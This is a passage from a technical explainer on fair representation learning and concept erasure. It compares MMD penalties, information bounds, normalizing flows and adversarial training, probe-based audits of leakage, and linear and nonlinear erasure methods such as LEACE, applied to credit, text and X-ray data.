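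MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between groups

Here k(z, z′) = exp(−c (z − z′)²) measures similarity. It is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. With enough data, MMD is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

In the earlier two-prototype example, everyone in group 0 had a first probability of 0.5, while half of group 1 had 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Comparing averages misses this difference because both groups average 0.5. The MMD penalty detects it because, with c = 6.25, the average similarity is 1 within group 0, 0.51 within group 1 and 0.37 between the groups, which makes MMD about 0.77.

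Computing MMD exactly requires comparing every pair of records in a batch, so Louizos and colleagues approximate it with 500 random features. If there are more than two groups, they compare each one with the whole population. They also warn against training without the task label when A and Y are correlated, because Z may then become useless for predicting Y.

### Penalizing information without an adversary

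Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, start from mutual information itself. When the encoder computes Z from X alone, the information that Z carries about A can be split as follows:

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

In words, it is everything Z reveals about the record, minus what Z still reveals to someone who already knows A. Neither part is easy to compute for a neural network, so Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound:

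I(Z; A) ≤ E[KL(q(Z | X) ‖ q(Z))] − E[log p(X | Z, A)] − H(X | A)

The first term measures how much each record's Z differs from the overall distribution of Z. It shrinks as the encoder adds noise or gives different records similar representations. The second term is the error of a decoder that reconstructs the record from Z and A. The last term is a fixed property of the data, so it doesn't affect training. Information about A in Z increases the first term without reducing the second, because the decoder already has A. Training adds λ times this bound to the task loss.

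The main advantage over an adversary is that this bound is an upper bound on the leakage I(Z; A). An adversary's log loss L_A gives only a lower bound, I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) − L_A. With two equal groups, H(A) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.95 bits means that Z leaks at least 0.05 bits. But a better adversary might reach a loss of 0.6 bits, which would mean that Z leaks at least 0.4. Lowering an upper bound cannot hide leakage in this way. However, H(X | A) is usually unknown, so the number of bits that remain cannot be calculated from the training loss.

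Moyer's encoder also needs the attribute A only during training, whereas Louizos's encoder takes A as an input for every new record, and collecting A may be expensive or legally risky.

### Normalizing flows

Another approach is to give each group its own encoder. Suppose incomes, in thousands, follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and with mean 40 and standard deviation 5 in group 1. The bureau could use these two encoders:

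f₀(x) = (x − 50) / 10 and f₁(x) = (x − 40) / 5

Both groups now have the same standard normal distribution. An income of 60 in group 0 and an income of 45 in group 1 both become 1, so someone who sees only the 1 cannot tell which group it came from. Anyone who also knew the group could recover the exact income.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, do this for whole records. A normalizing flow is a chain of learned transformations, each of which can be run backwards. This makes it possible to calculate the density of Z in each group:

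log p_Z(z | a) = log p(f_a⁻¹(z) | a) + log |det ∂f_a⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The first term is the density of the original record that would produce z. The second term corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around that record. Training brings the two groups' distributions of Z as close together as possible while keeping Z useful for the task.

The best adversary picks the group in which z has the higher density, so with both densities available, nobody has to train one. The method's guarantees about later users are based on this adversary, but they depend on knowing how X is distributed in each group. In practice the bureau has to estimate those distributions, and the guarantees apply to the estimates. Balunović and colleagues developed the method for an attribute with two values. The bureau must also know A to choose the right encoder for each new applicant.

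### Noise and rounding

A single reversible encoder used for everyone removes no information about A. It gives every different record a different Z, so Z identifies the record and reveals everything the record does about A. Cerrato and colleagues prove that I(Z; A) = I(X; A) for any noise-free network in which each layer maps different inputs to different outputs. Training such a network can make A harder for a classifier to find in Z, but Z still contains the information.

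An encoder removes information only if different records can produce the same Z. Adding random noise makes the records' distributions over Z overlap, as in the methods of Louizos and Moyer, while rounding gives many records the same code.

BinaryMI, one of the methods that Cerrato and colleagues tested, combines noise with rounding. Each neuron in the representation layer computes a probability, then draws a 0 or a 1 with that probability. Because the outputs are binary, ten neurons can form only 1,024 different codes, and the method can calculate their mutual information with A directly and use it as L_hide. Cerrato's team also built DetBinaryMI, which rounds without the random draw, to learn whether the noise or the rounding was responsible for any hiding.

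These methods assume that a small number of bits is enough for the task, and perhaps for later tasks too. Noise and rounding alone are not enough to hide A, since a single bit can still record it perfectly. The penalty determines which information the encoder discards.

### Which methods are still in use

Most of these designs are several years old, and neural networks have largely replaced prototypes in new work, but researchers still often compare new methods with the older ones. In 2024, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods, including prototypes, gradient reversal, the variational fair autoencoder and Moyer's information penalty. For flows, they chose a different design from Balunović's, partly because the chosen design does not need A for new records. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness, includes the prototype method and lets users set its three weights.

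*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) compares a new method with variants of earlier ones. Some of these variants use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adversarial training with log loss estimates, and others use integral probability metrics, a class of distances that includes MMD. The new method also uses MMD, so distribution matching still appears in new methods as well as in baselines.

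### What the methods require

The families differ in whether the bureau has to know A after training.

| Method | How it measures dependence on A | Is A needed for new records? |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Gap between average probabilities | Only with separate distance weights |
| Adversarial training | Success of a trained classifier | Optional |
| Variational fair autoencoder | MMD | Yes |
| Moyer's information penalty | Upper bound on I(Z; A) | No |
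| Fair normalizing flows | Distance between calculated densities | Yes |
| Binary neurons | Mutual information with A | No |

All of them need A during training, so someone has to decide in advance which attribute to hide, and the training data must record it. Training an encoder to hide race doesn't train it to hide religion, except to the extent that the two are correlated. The bureau could add more attributes, but each one multiplies the number of groups. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 customers in the German credit data, so most combinations would have one member or none.

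The labels can be simple. Edwards and Storkey used an adversary to train a network to remove surnames printed on photographs of faces. They needed to know only which pictures had text, and did not need the same picture with and without it.

Attributes such as age are harder to hide because the older methods compare a small number of groups. Researchers usually divide people into bands, such as over and under 70, but Z can be independent of the band and still reveal age. For example, if Z records whether each person is in the older or younger half of their band, it takes both values equally often in each band but still separates people of 20 from people of 60. Kong and colleagues avoid bands by comparing the distribution of Z at each age with its distribution for everyone. Since there may be only one person of any exact age, they estimate the distribution at each age by giving more weight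 to people of similar ages.

The training data must also contain people with different values of A. If everyone belongs to one group, an adversary can always be right by giving the same answer, so it provides the encoder no signal, and MMD has no second group to compare. The representation can still leak A later. Song and Shmatikov's gender networks leaked race after training on faces of a single race, and none of these penalties could have prevented that without faces of other races.

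## Recovering a hidden attribute with a new classifier

After training, the credit bureau needs to check whether its encoder really hides the protected attribute A. The usual method is to try to recover A from the encoder's output. The bureau freezes the encoder's weights, runs labelled records through it to get representations Z, and trains a probe to predict A from Z. If the probe predicts A better than guessing would for people outside its training data, Z leaks A.

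When one group is much larger than the others, a probe can reach high accuracy by always predicting that group. Researchers therefore either test on equal numbers from each group or use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probe's accuracy on each group. With two groups, blind guessing then scores 50%.

A failed probe shows only that this particular classifier, with this amount of training data, found nothing.

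### An adversary at 49% and a probe at 56%

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how misleading it can be to rely on the adversary from training instead of a new classifier. They deleted the emojis and usernames from about 160,000 tweets, then trained networks to predict either whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative (the sentiment task) or whether it had named another user (the mention task). The attributes to hide were the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from the writer's location and choice of words.

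They balanced the data so that both groups had the same share of each task label. Unlike Y in the loan example, the task label therefore carried no information about the group.

They then added an adversary through gradient reversal. In the network that predicted sentiment while hiding race, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the training data, it was 49.0%, no better than guessing. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets as the adversary, still predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. With 10,000 test tweets, chance alone would typically move a score by about half a percentage point.

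| Task | Hidden attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored around 50% in all four cases. Adversarial training did remove some information about race, but it barely affected gender and age.

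Overfitting could explain the leak if adversarial training had removed the attribute from the encodings of the training tweets but not from those of new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The probes still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute leaked even from tweets used in adversarial training. Rare words may explain part of the leak. Tweets that the probes classified consistently tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and training has few chances to remove a rare word's link to a group.

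Strengthening the adversary reduced the leakage only a little and never eliminated it. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment network from 56.0% to 54.8%, but ten prevented the network from learning its task.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study that Elazar co-wrote, found that the probe for the mention task did poorly on new samples from the same source and on other kinds of text. The study concluded that the probe had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. For example, the gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, so a probe might have learned to recognise individual writers. This weakens the mention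 results. The sentiment result looks firmer, because the probe reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. A bank that had labels for its own customers could also train a new probe instead of relying on an old one to transfer.

### Why a beaten adversary proves little

The adversary and the probe had the same architecture and data. But the probe learned from a frozen encoder, while the adversary had to adapt to one that kept changing in response to it.

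In an extreme case, suppose Z is +1 for everyone in group 1 and −1 for everyone in group 0. The adversary learns that +1 means group 1. Gradient reversal then pushes the encoder to swap the two codes, so the adversary misclassifies everyone. It learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps the codes back. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, but if training stops with either assignment, a new probe trained on Z would identify everyone's group correctly.

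In real training, the encoder still has to defeat only the current adversary, and it can do so by moving information about A into a form that this adversary has not yet learned to use. Madras's guarantee requires the best possible adversary, and a network trained in small steps against a changing encoder may be far from that. The adversary's architecture also limits the result. Balunović and colleagues point out that adversarial methods are fair only with respect to the family of adversaries used in training.

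### From a probe's accuracy to unequal decisions

An accuracy of 56% may sound harmless, but a probe is also a decision rule. Suppose the bank approves everyone whom the probe assigns to group 0. Let t₀ be the share of group 0 that the probe classifies correctly, and t₁ the same share for group 1. The balanced accuracy is b = (t₀ + t₁) / 2. The bank approves a share t₀ of group 0 and, through the probe's mistakes, a share 1 − t₁ of group 1. The demographic parity gap is therefore:

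t₀ − (1 − t₁) = t₀ + t₁ − 1 = 2b − 1

With a balanced accuracy of 56%, the gap in approval rates between the groups could be 0.12. If the probe is equally accurate in both groups, the bank could approve 560 of 1,000 applicants from group 0 and 440 of 1,000 from group 1. With a balanced accuracy of 63.1%, the gap could be 0.26.

For the best possible probe, 2b − 1 is also the upper limit that Madras and colleagues derived on the gap for any rule based on Z. Any actual probe gives only a lower bound on the largest gap that Z permits.

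Fair normalizing flows provide a ceiling on balanced accuracy, calculated from the estimated densities, which shows how far a trained classifier falls short. When Parikh and colleagues applied flows to the COMPAS data, a trained adversary reached 52% and the ceiling was 56%. A regulator who relied on the adversary alone would have expected a gap of at most 0.04, but a better classifier might have produced a gap of 0.12. On the census income data, the adversary reached the ceiling of 55%.

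The formula gives the gap that a hostile bank could create. A bank that only wants to predict repayment may create a much smaller gap when it uses Z.

In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, a guarded attribute (one that no probe can predict better than by guessing) guarantees demographic parity but not equalized odds, although they argue that it guarantees both. Suppose half of each group has a positive task label, and Z is a single bit that matches the label for 90% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, among positives and negatives alike. The bit is then positive for half of each group, so it carries no information about A. But a classifier that predicts the label from this bit has true positive rates of 90% for group 0 and 60% for group 1.

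### Stronger censoring did not help

Song and Shmatikov ran the same kind of test on the networks that had leaked race, identity and authorship when trained without any attempt to hide them. They retrained the networks with two established methods, an adversary and Moyer's information penalty, and gave the probe the same architecture as the adversary.

| Hidden attribute | Guessing | No hiding | Adversary | Information penalty |
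|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band, from health records | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Race, from a face | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Which of 500 people, from a face | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Kind of scene, from a photograph | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Author of a tweet | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not tested |
| Author of a Yelp review | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | not tested |

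The adversary left most of the leakage in place for health records, identities and tweets. On tweets it also cut accuracy at the main task, predicting the writer's age, from 76.2% to 58.0%.

Giving the adversary more weight in training, to hide the attribute better, harmed the main task for identities and tweets, while the probe did about as well as before or slightly worse. For race and Yelp authors, the probe became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have dominated training so much that censoring became counterproductive. Raising the weight of the information penalty on A eventually stopped three of the networks from learning their main task, without making the probe less accurate.

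They conclude that censoring cannot suppress this information, but their own table contains one near exception. With the information penalty, the probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the scene network's accuracy at classifying photographs as indoors or outdoors fell from 91.4% to 89.8%. How well censoring works may depend on the attribute and the data as much as on the method.

The amount of leakage measured also depends on the probe. An earlier paper reported much less leakage from adversarially trained networks, but it used logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary in training. Song and Shmatikov developed a stronger attack, which they called de-censoring. They trained an ordinary network to predict the hidden attribute, then trained a small converter to turn each censored representation into an approximation of that network's representation of the same picture.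 Converting the representations raised the probe's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% for race in faces, and from 12.6% to 19.7% for the kind of scene in photographs. The converter received nothing about each picture except its censored representation, so that representation must already have contained the additional information.

Hiding an attribute in one layer also leaves it exposed in the others, which matters if the bank receives the whole network rather than only Z. Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the gender network, then retrained it to identify people, starting from an earlier layer. The retrained network did better than one trained from scratch on the same small dataset. Censoring the first layer prevented this, but at full strength it reduced accuracy on gender by 45 percentage points.

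### Eight methods against an automated search

Elazar and Goldberg, like Song and Shmatikov, chose their probes by hand. Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning, software that tries many types of classifier and settings and keeps the best. They tested eight methods on six datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. For each of 15 random splits of the data, they tuned a network for its main task, retrained it at eleven values of γ from 0 to 1, and ran the automated search on every resulting representation. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated ones.

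Four methods brought the search close to guessing at high values of γ. These were the variational fair autoencoder, Moyer's information penalty, BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI, all of which add noise or round their outputs. The other four were prototypes, gradient reversal, a normalizing flow and a network with an MMD penalty. They produce exact, unrounded numbers, and the search stayed well above guessing at many or all values of γ. (The prototype method counts as noise-free here because the AIF360 version returns the same continuous values every time.)

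DetBinaryMI rounds without adding noise, so noise was not essential. But the two sets of methods also differ in their penalties and architectures, so noise and rounding may not explain the whole difference.

A user who looked only at the decisions would have missed the leakage. All eight methods offered a similar trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions on most datasets. On the COMPAS data, gradient reversal produced fair decisions from a representation that still leaked race. Cerrato's team points out that when A and Y are correlated, a weak classifier can look fair because it predicts Y badly.

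### What the theorem proves

Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaks by their theorem that a noise-free network keeps all the information about A if every layer is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs give different outputs. Write H for entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. The proof has four steps:

1. Each value of Z comes from exactly one record, so Z and X are equally uncertain: H(Z) = H(X).
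2. The same is true if A is included: H(Z, A) = H(X, A).
3. Subtracting H(A) from both sides gives H(Z | A) = H(X | A).
4. Therefore I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A) = H(X) − H(X | A) = I(X; A).

The steps are correct, so the conclusion depends on whether real layers are one-to-one. Cerrato et al. assert that a layer is one-to-one whenever its activation function is, as tanh and the sigmoid are. They say this holds "even if m < d", that is, when the layer has fewer units than inputs.

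That is not true for continuous data. Suppose a layer has a single unit that computes z = tanh(income − debts), with both amounts in units of $100,000. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.2 gets the same z as one with 0.4 and 0.1. A layer with fewer units than inputs always has some direction in which a record can change without changing Z. If the groups differ only in that direction, for example because incomes and debts in group 1 are both lower by the same amount, this layer hides A completely without noise or rounding.

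For a finite dataset, the claim is almost right. Two different records get the same Z only if the weights satisfy an exact equation. A file of 1,000 different records has 499,500 pairs, each with such an equation, and only a vanishingly small share of all possible weights satisfies any of them. Almost any choice of weights therefore keeps all the records distinct.

Distinct records can still be nearly impossible to tell apart. Suppose incomes are whole numbers of thousands and a layer computes income + 0.001 × A. For an income of 50, the layer outputs 50 for someone in group 0 and 50.001 for someone in group 1. The third decimal reveals everyone's group in principle, but a typical probe could easily miss it. Rounding to two decimals would erase it, leaving only what income itself reveals about the group. Cerrato's team acknowledges that information may become harder to extract and that computers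 store only a limited number of digits.

A dataset can also contain information about the people in it that doesn't help predict anything about new people. If the bureau replaced each record with a random customer number, the code would be one-to-one and the theorem would hold for that file. Anyone with a list of customers could look up each person's group, but a probe trained on some of the numbers could only guess the groups of new customers.

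The theorem therefore does not explain the leaks that the search found very well. Cerrato's team also tested gradient reversal with ReLU, an activation function that is not one-to-one because it turns every negative input into zero. The theorem does not apply to that network, yet the network did not consistently remove the information either. More likely, training failed to remove information that the network could have discarded.

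### An audit of 51 settings on chest X-rays

Researchers still use adversarial removal. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) use it to predict the age of mice from gene activity in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, but note that a representation may still leak information after stronger adversarial training.

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues reported tests of adversarial training on chest X-rays, with patients' sex as the attribute to hide. They tried eight adversary strengths with five training runs each, and probes could still recover sex. In one set of results, for networks that detect fluid in the lungs, the probe's AUC was 0.95, although the demographic parity gap was only 0.07. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, that AUC corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 88%, and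 a hostile user could use the probe to create a demographic parity gap of roughly 0.75.

They also compared 51 settings of many methods on the same diagnosis, using several types of probe and strict criteria for how close to guessing the results had to be. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Diagnosis | Probe for sex | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
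| Ordinary network | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 of 1 |
| Constant output | 0.500 | 0.502 | 1 of 1 |
| Prototypes | 0.834–0.836 | 0.610–0.758 | 0 of 3 |
| Normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 | 0 of 6 |
| Several adversaries at once | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 | 1 of 3 |
| MMD penalty | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 | 1 of 5 |
| Noisy encoder with MMD penalty | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 | 3 of 3 |

The constant output passed because, like the constant in the loan example, it contains no information, not even what the task needs. A probe's score therefore means little unless the main task's accuracy is reported with it. Using several adversaries succeeded in only one setting, which passed on the test images but failed on a separate set used during development. Some other methods passed with linear probes but failed with more flexible ones.

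The noisy encoder passed all three times, in line with Cerrato's results, but only when the probe was given one representation per patient. The encoder draws new noise each time it processes an X-ray, and averaging many draws cancels most of it. If the two groups' average values of Z differ by 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best guess of a patient's group from one draw is right 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, and the guess is right 84% of the time. When Parikh's team gave the probe repeated draws, or the average that the encoder computes before adding noise, the noisy encoder failed. A hospital using this method would have to draw the noise once for each patient and keep the result.

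This comparison used one training run per setting and one diagnosis, and Parikh and colleagues warn that it does not show that any method fails in general. They also tried releasing only a score for the diagnosis instead of the full representation. Three versions that did not use the patient's sex passed even with repeated releases, with diagnostic AUCs of 0.825 to 0.829. But a score for fluid in the lungs is little help to a hospital that needs to predict something else, and releasing only the score did not change the underlying network.

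## Erasing an attribute from a trained model's representations

Adversarial training and similar methods change the encoder during training. Most people who use a large language model receive it already trained and cannot afford to retrain it, but they can still edit the representations it computes. Concept erasure edits these representations so that nobody can recover a chosen attribute from them. Most erasure methods assume that an attribute such as gender corresponds to a direction in the space of representations. If so, subtracting each representation's component along that direction should remove the attribute.

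### Gender as a direction between words

Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that a widely used embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's gender bias by its component along the line from "she" to "he". To debias the embedding, they estimated a gender direction g, of length 1, from ten pairs of gendered words. They then subtracted it from every word w that is not gendered by definition:

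w′ = w − (w · g) g

Bolukbasi's team also adjusted pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained a new embedding that concentrated gender information in the last number of each word's vector, so that users could drop that number. Both methods removed most of the bias, as measured by the metric Bolukbasi's team had introduced.

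Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the debiased embeddings. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and clustered their debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Embedding | Clusters that match gender, before and after | Classifier accuracy, before and after |
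|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi's method | 99.9%, 92.5% | 98.3%, 88.9% |
| Zhao's method | 100%, 85.6% | 98.7%, 96.5% |

Information about gender survived because subtracting one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Among names of professions, Bolukbasi's method reduced the correlation between a word's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours only from 0.75 to 0.61. The neighbours act as proxies for gender, as the other columns of a loan record do for A after the bureau deletes it. Gonen and Goldberg worried more about programs that screen CVs than about analogies. Such a program could learn to prefer one set of stereotyped words to another without ever using "he" or "she".

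### Removing one direction after another

If one hand-picked direction is not enough, a program can learn additional directions from labelled data. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection to do this.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict A from the representation z. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract the component of every representation along w, so that z′ = z − (w · z / w · w) w. The classifier now gives everyone the same score. (The nullspace in the method's name is the set of points where w · z = 0.)
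3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier can beat guessing the most common group.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on the embeddings of 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could at first tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which they expected because they had set out to defeat only linear classifiers.

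They also noticed that an attribute can be guarded in a whole dataset but not within part of it. For example, a linear probe might fail to tell men from women across all professions but still succeed among nurses. For fair classification, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession, which pushes the representation towards class-conditional invariance.

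Every round removes at least one dimension, along with any useful information in it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, removing the direction between the two groups' means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and changed the rest of the embedding less.

### The smallest linear edit

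Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one step can be enough. A linear probe computes a score b + w · z, and training adjusts b and w to minimize a loss. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant answer if and only if the mean of Z is the same in every group. This holds for every convex loss, including the log loss that most probes use.

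The proof that equal means are sufficient takes one line. Averaging the inputs of a convex function never gives a higher value than averaging its outputs, so replacing each person's representation with the group's mean cannot raise the expected loss:

E[L(b + w · Z, A)] ≥ E[L(b + w · E[Z | A], A)] = E[L(b + w · E[Z], A)]

The last expression is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same score. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can lower its log loss by giving a small weight to the direction between them.

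Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change:

r(z) = z − W⁺ P W (z − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, P keeps only the directions that covary with A, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to:

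r(z) = z − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The vector δ is the difference between the group means, and the term in brackets is a number that sets how far each point moves along δ.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂. The first is 1 for applicants with a high income and −1 for those with a low one, and both values are equally common in each group. The second is z₁ + 1 for members of group 1 and z₁ − 1 for members of group 0. Then μ = (0, 0) and δ = (0, 2). The variances are 1 and 2, and the covariance is 1. The bracket equals (z₂ − z₁) / 2, so the edit turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁, z₁).

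| Applicant | Original | Projection along δ | LEACE | One nullspace round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, low income | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| Group 0, high income | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Group 1, low income | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Group 1, high income | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The simple projection and LEACE both hide the group completely here and keep income. The average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE, which uses the first number to estimate how much of the second is due to income. Nullspace projection does worse. Its first round removes the direction z₂ − z₁, which the best linear classifier uses to identify every applicant's group. The group means still differ, at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so a second round removes the only remaining direction, and income with it.

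Belrose and colleagues found something similar in the language model BERT. They tried to erase information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance, whereas LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. A linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

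### Equal means, different spreads

Groups can have the same mean and still differ, as in the earlier two-prototype example. Suppose Z is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups but with a standard deviation of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. LEACE leaves Z unchanged because there is no difference in means to remove. But a probe that predicts "group 0" whenever Z is between −1.57 and 1.57 is right for 88% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, or 74% overall.

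Applying a cut-off to a linear score can still treat these groups differently. If a bank approves everyone with z above 1.5, it approves 7% of group 0 and 31% of group 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a linear score has the same average in both groups and that a linear classifier trained on a convex loss predicts group no better than a constant would. The theorem does not guarantee that the same share of each group falls above a given cut-off. The paper's summary, that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", is therefore easy to read too broadly.

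Classifiers with three or more classes raise a related problem. Suppose the bank offers small, medium and large loans, gives each a linear score, and picks the highest:

- small: −z − 1.57
- medium: 0
- large: z − 1.57

Each score has the same average in both groups. Yet the medium loan goes to 88% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so anyone who sees only the size of an applicant's loan can guess the group with 74% accuracy. Picking the highest score and turning the scores into probabilities are both nonlinear steps. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that, under certain assumptions, a later classifier with two classes cannot recover an attribute guarded in this linear sense, but one with more classes sometimes can. The assumptions matter, because in the example above the bank's cut-off at 1.5 made even a yes-or-no decision depend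 on the group.

A deep network applies nonlinear steps at every layer, so it can turn a difference in spread at one layer into a difference in means at the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit a separate LEACE edit for each layer, from first to last, using representations already changed by the earlier edits. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, its error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model must have relied on the part-of-speech information. An older linear method raised the error to 3.24, and they attribute the extra error to damage to other useful features.

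### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Belrose and colleagues doubted that any method could block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless its designers knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Three methods published in 2025 and 2026 are nonetheless designed to block every nonlinear probe, by making the groups' whole distributions match.

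*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces **LEOPARD**, which is still a projection but removes many more dimensions than LEACE. Training searches for the projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between groups, the distance measure also used in the variational fair autoencoder. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The better version applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone had trouble removing strong linear signals.

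*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents **Obliviator**, which uses a measure of dependence called HSIC. Whereas LEACE makes the covariance between Z and A zero, HSIC adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of Z and functions of A, so it also detects differences in spread. In the example above, z has no covariance with the group, but z² does. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent. Obliviator lowers HSIC gradually, in rounds. In each round, a small network first learns to reduce the HSIC between its outputs and A while keeping the HSIC between its outputs and the original representation high. A second step recombines the outputs into features that are informative about the original representation and have no covariance with A. These features become the input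 for the next round. If task labels are available, both steps can use them to preserve information needed for the task.

The third method replaces this procedure with a simpler one. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to compress the original representation and a decoder to rebuild it from the compressed version plus A, as in the variational fair autoencoder. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a weighted HSIC term. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is independent of A, the compressed version keeps as much information about the original as any deterministic representation independent of A can. Training on a finite sample may not reach this ideal.

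All three teams tested their methods on BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios dataset, with gender as the attribute to hide and profession as the one to predict. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, who ran it alongside their own method.

| Method | Probe for gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 of 768 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
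| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai's method | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing the most common answer | about 54% | 30–34% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different versions of the data and Saillenfest and Lemberger used a weaker probe. Still, all three methods reduce the probes' accuracy at predicting gender to near chance, and they lower accuracy on the main task by about 6 to 26 points.

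Results on other data were more mixed. When Saillenfest and Lemberger used LEOPARD to hide the race associated with a tweet's dialect, the probe's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two earlier nonlinear methods did better on both measures, with 53.7% for the probe and 73.9% for sentiment. LEOPARD uses a linear projection, which may have to remove many dimensions to erase a nonlinear signal.

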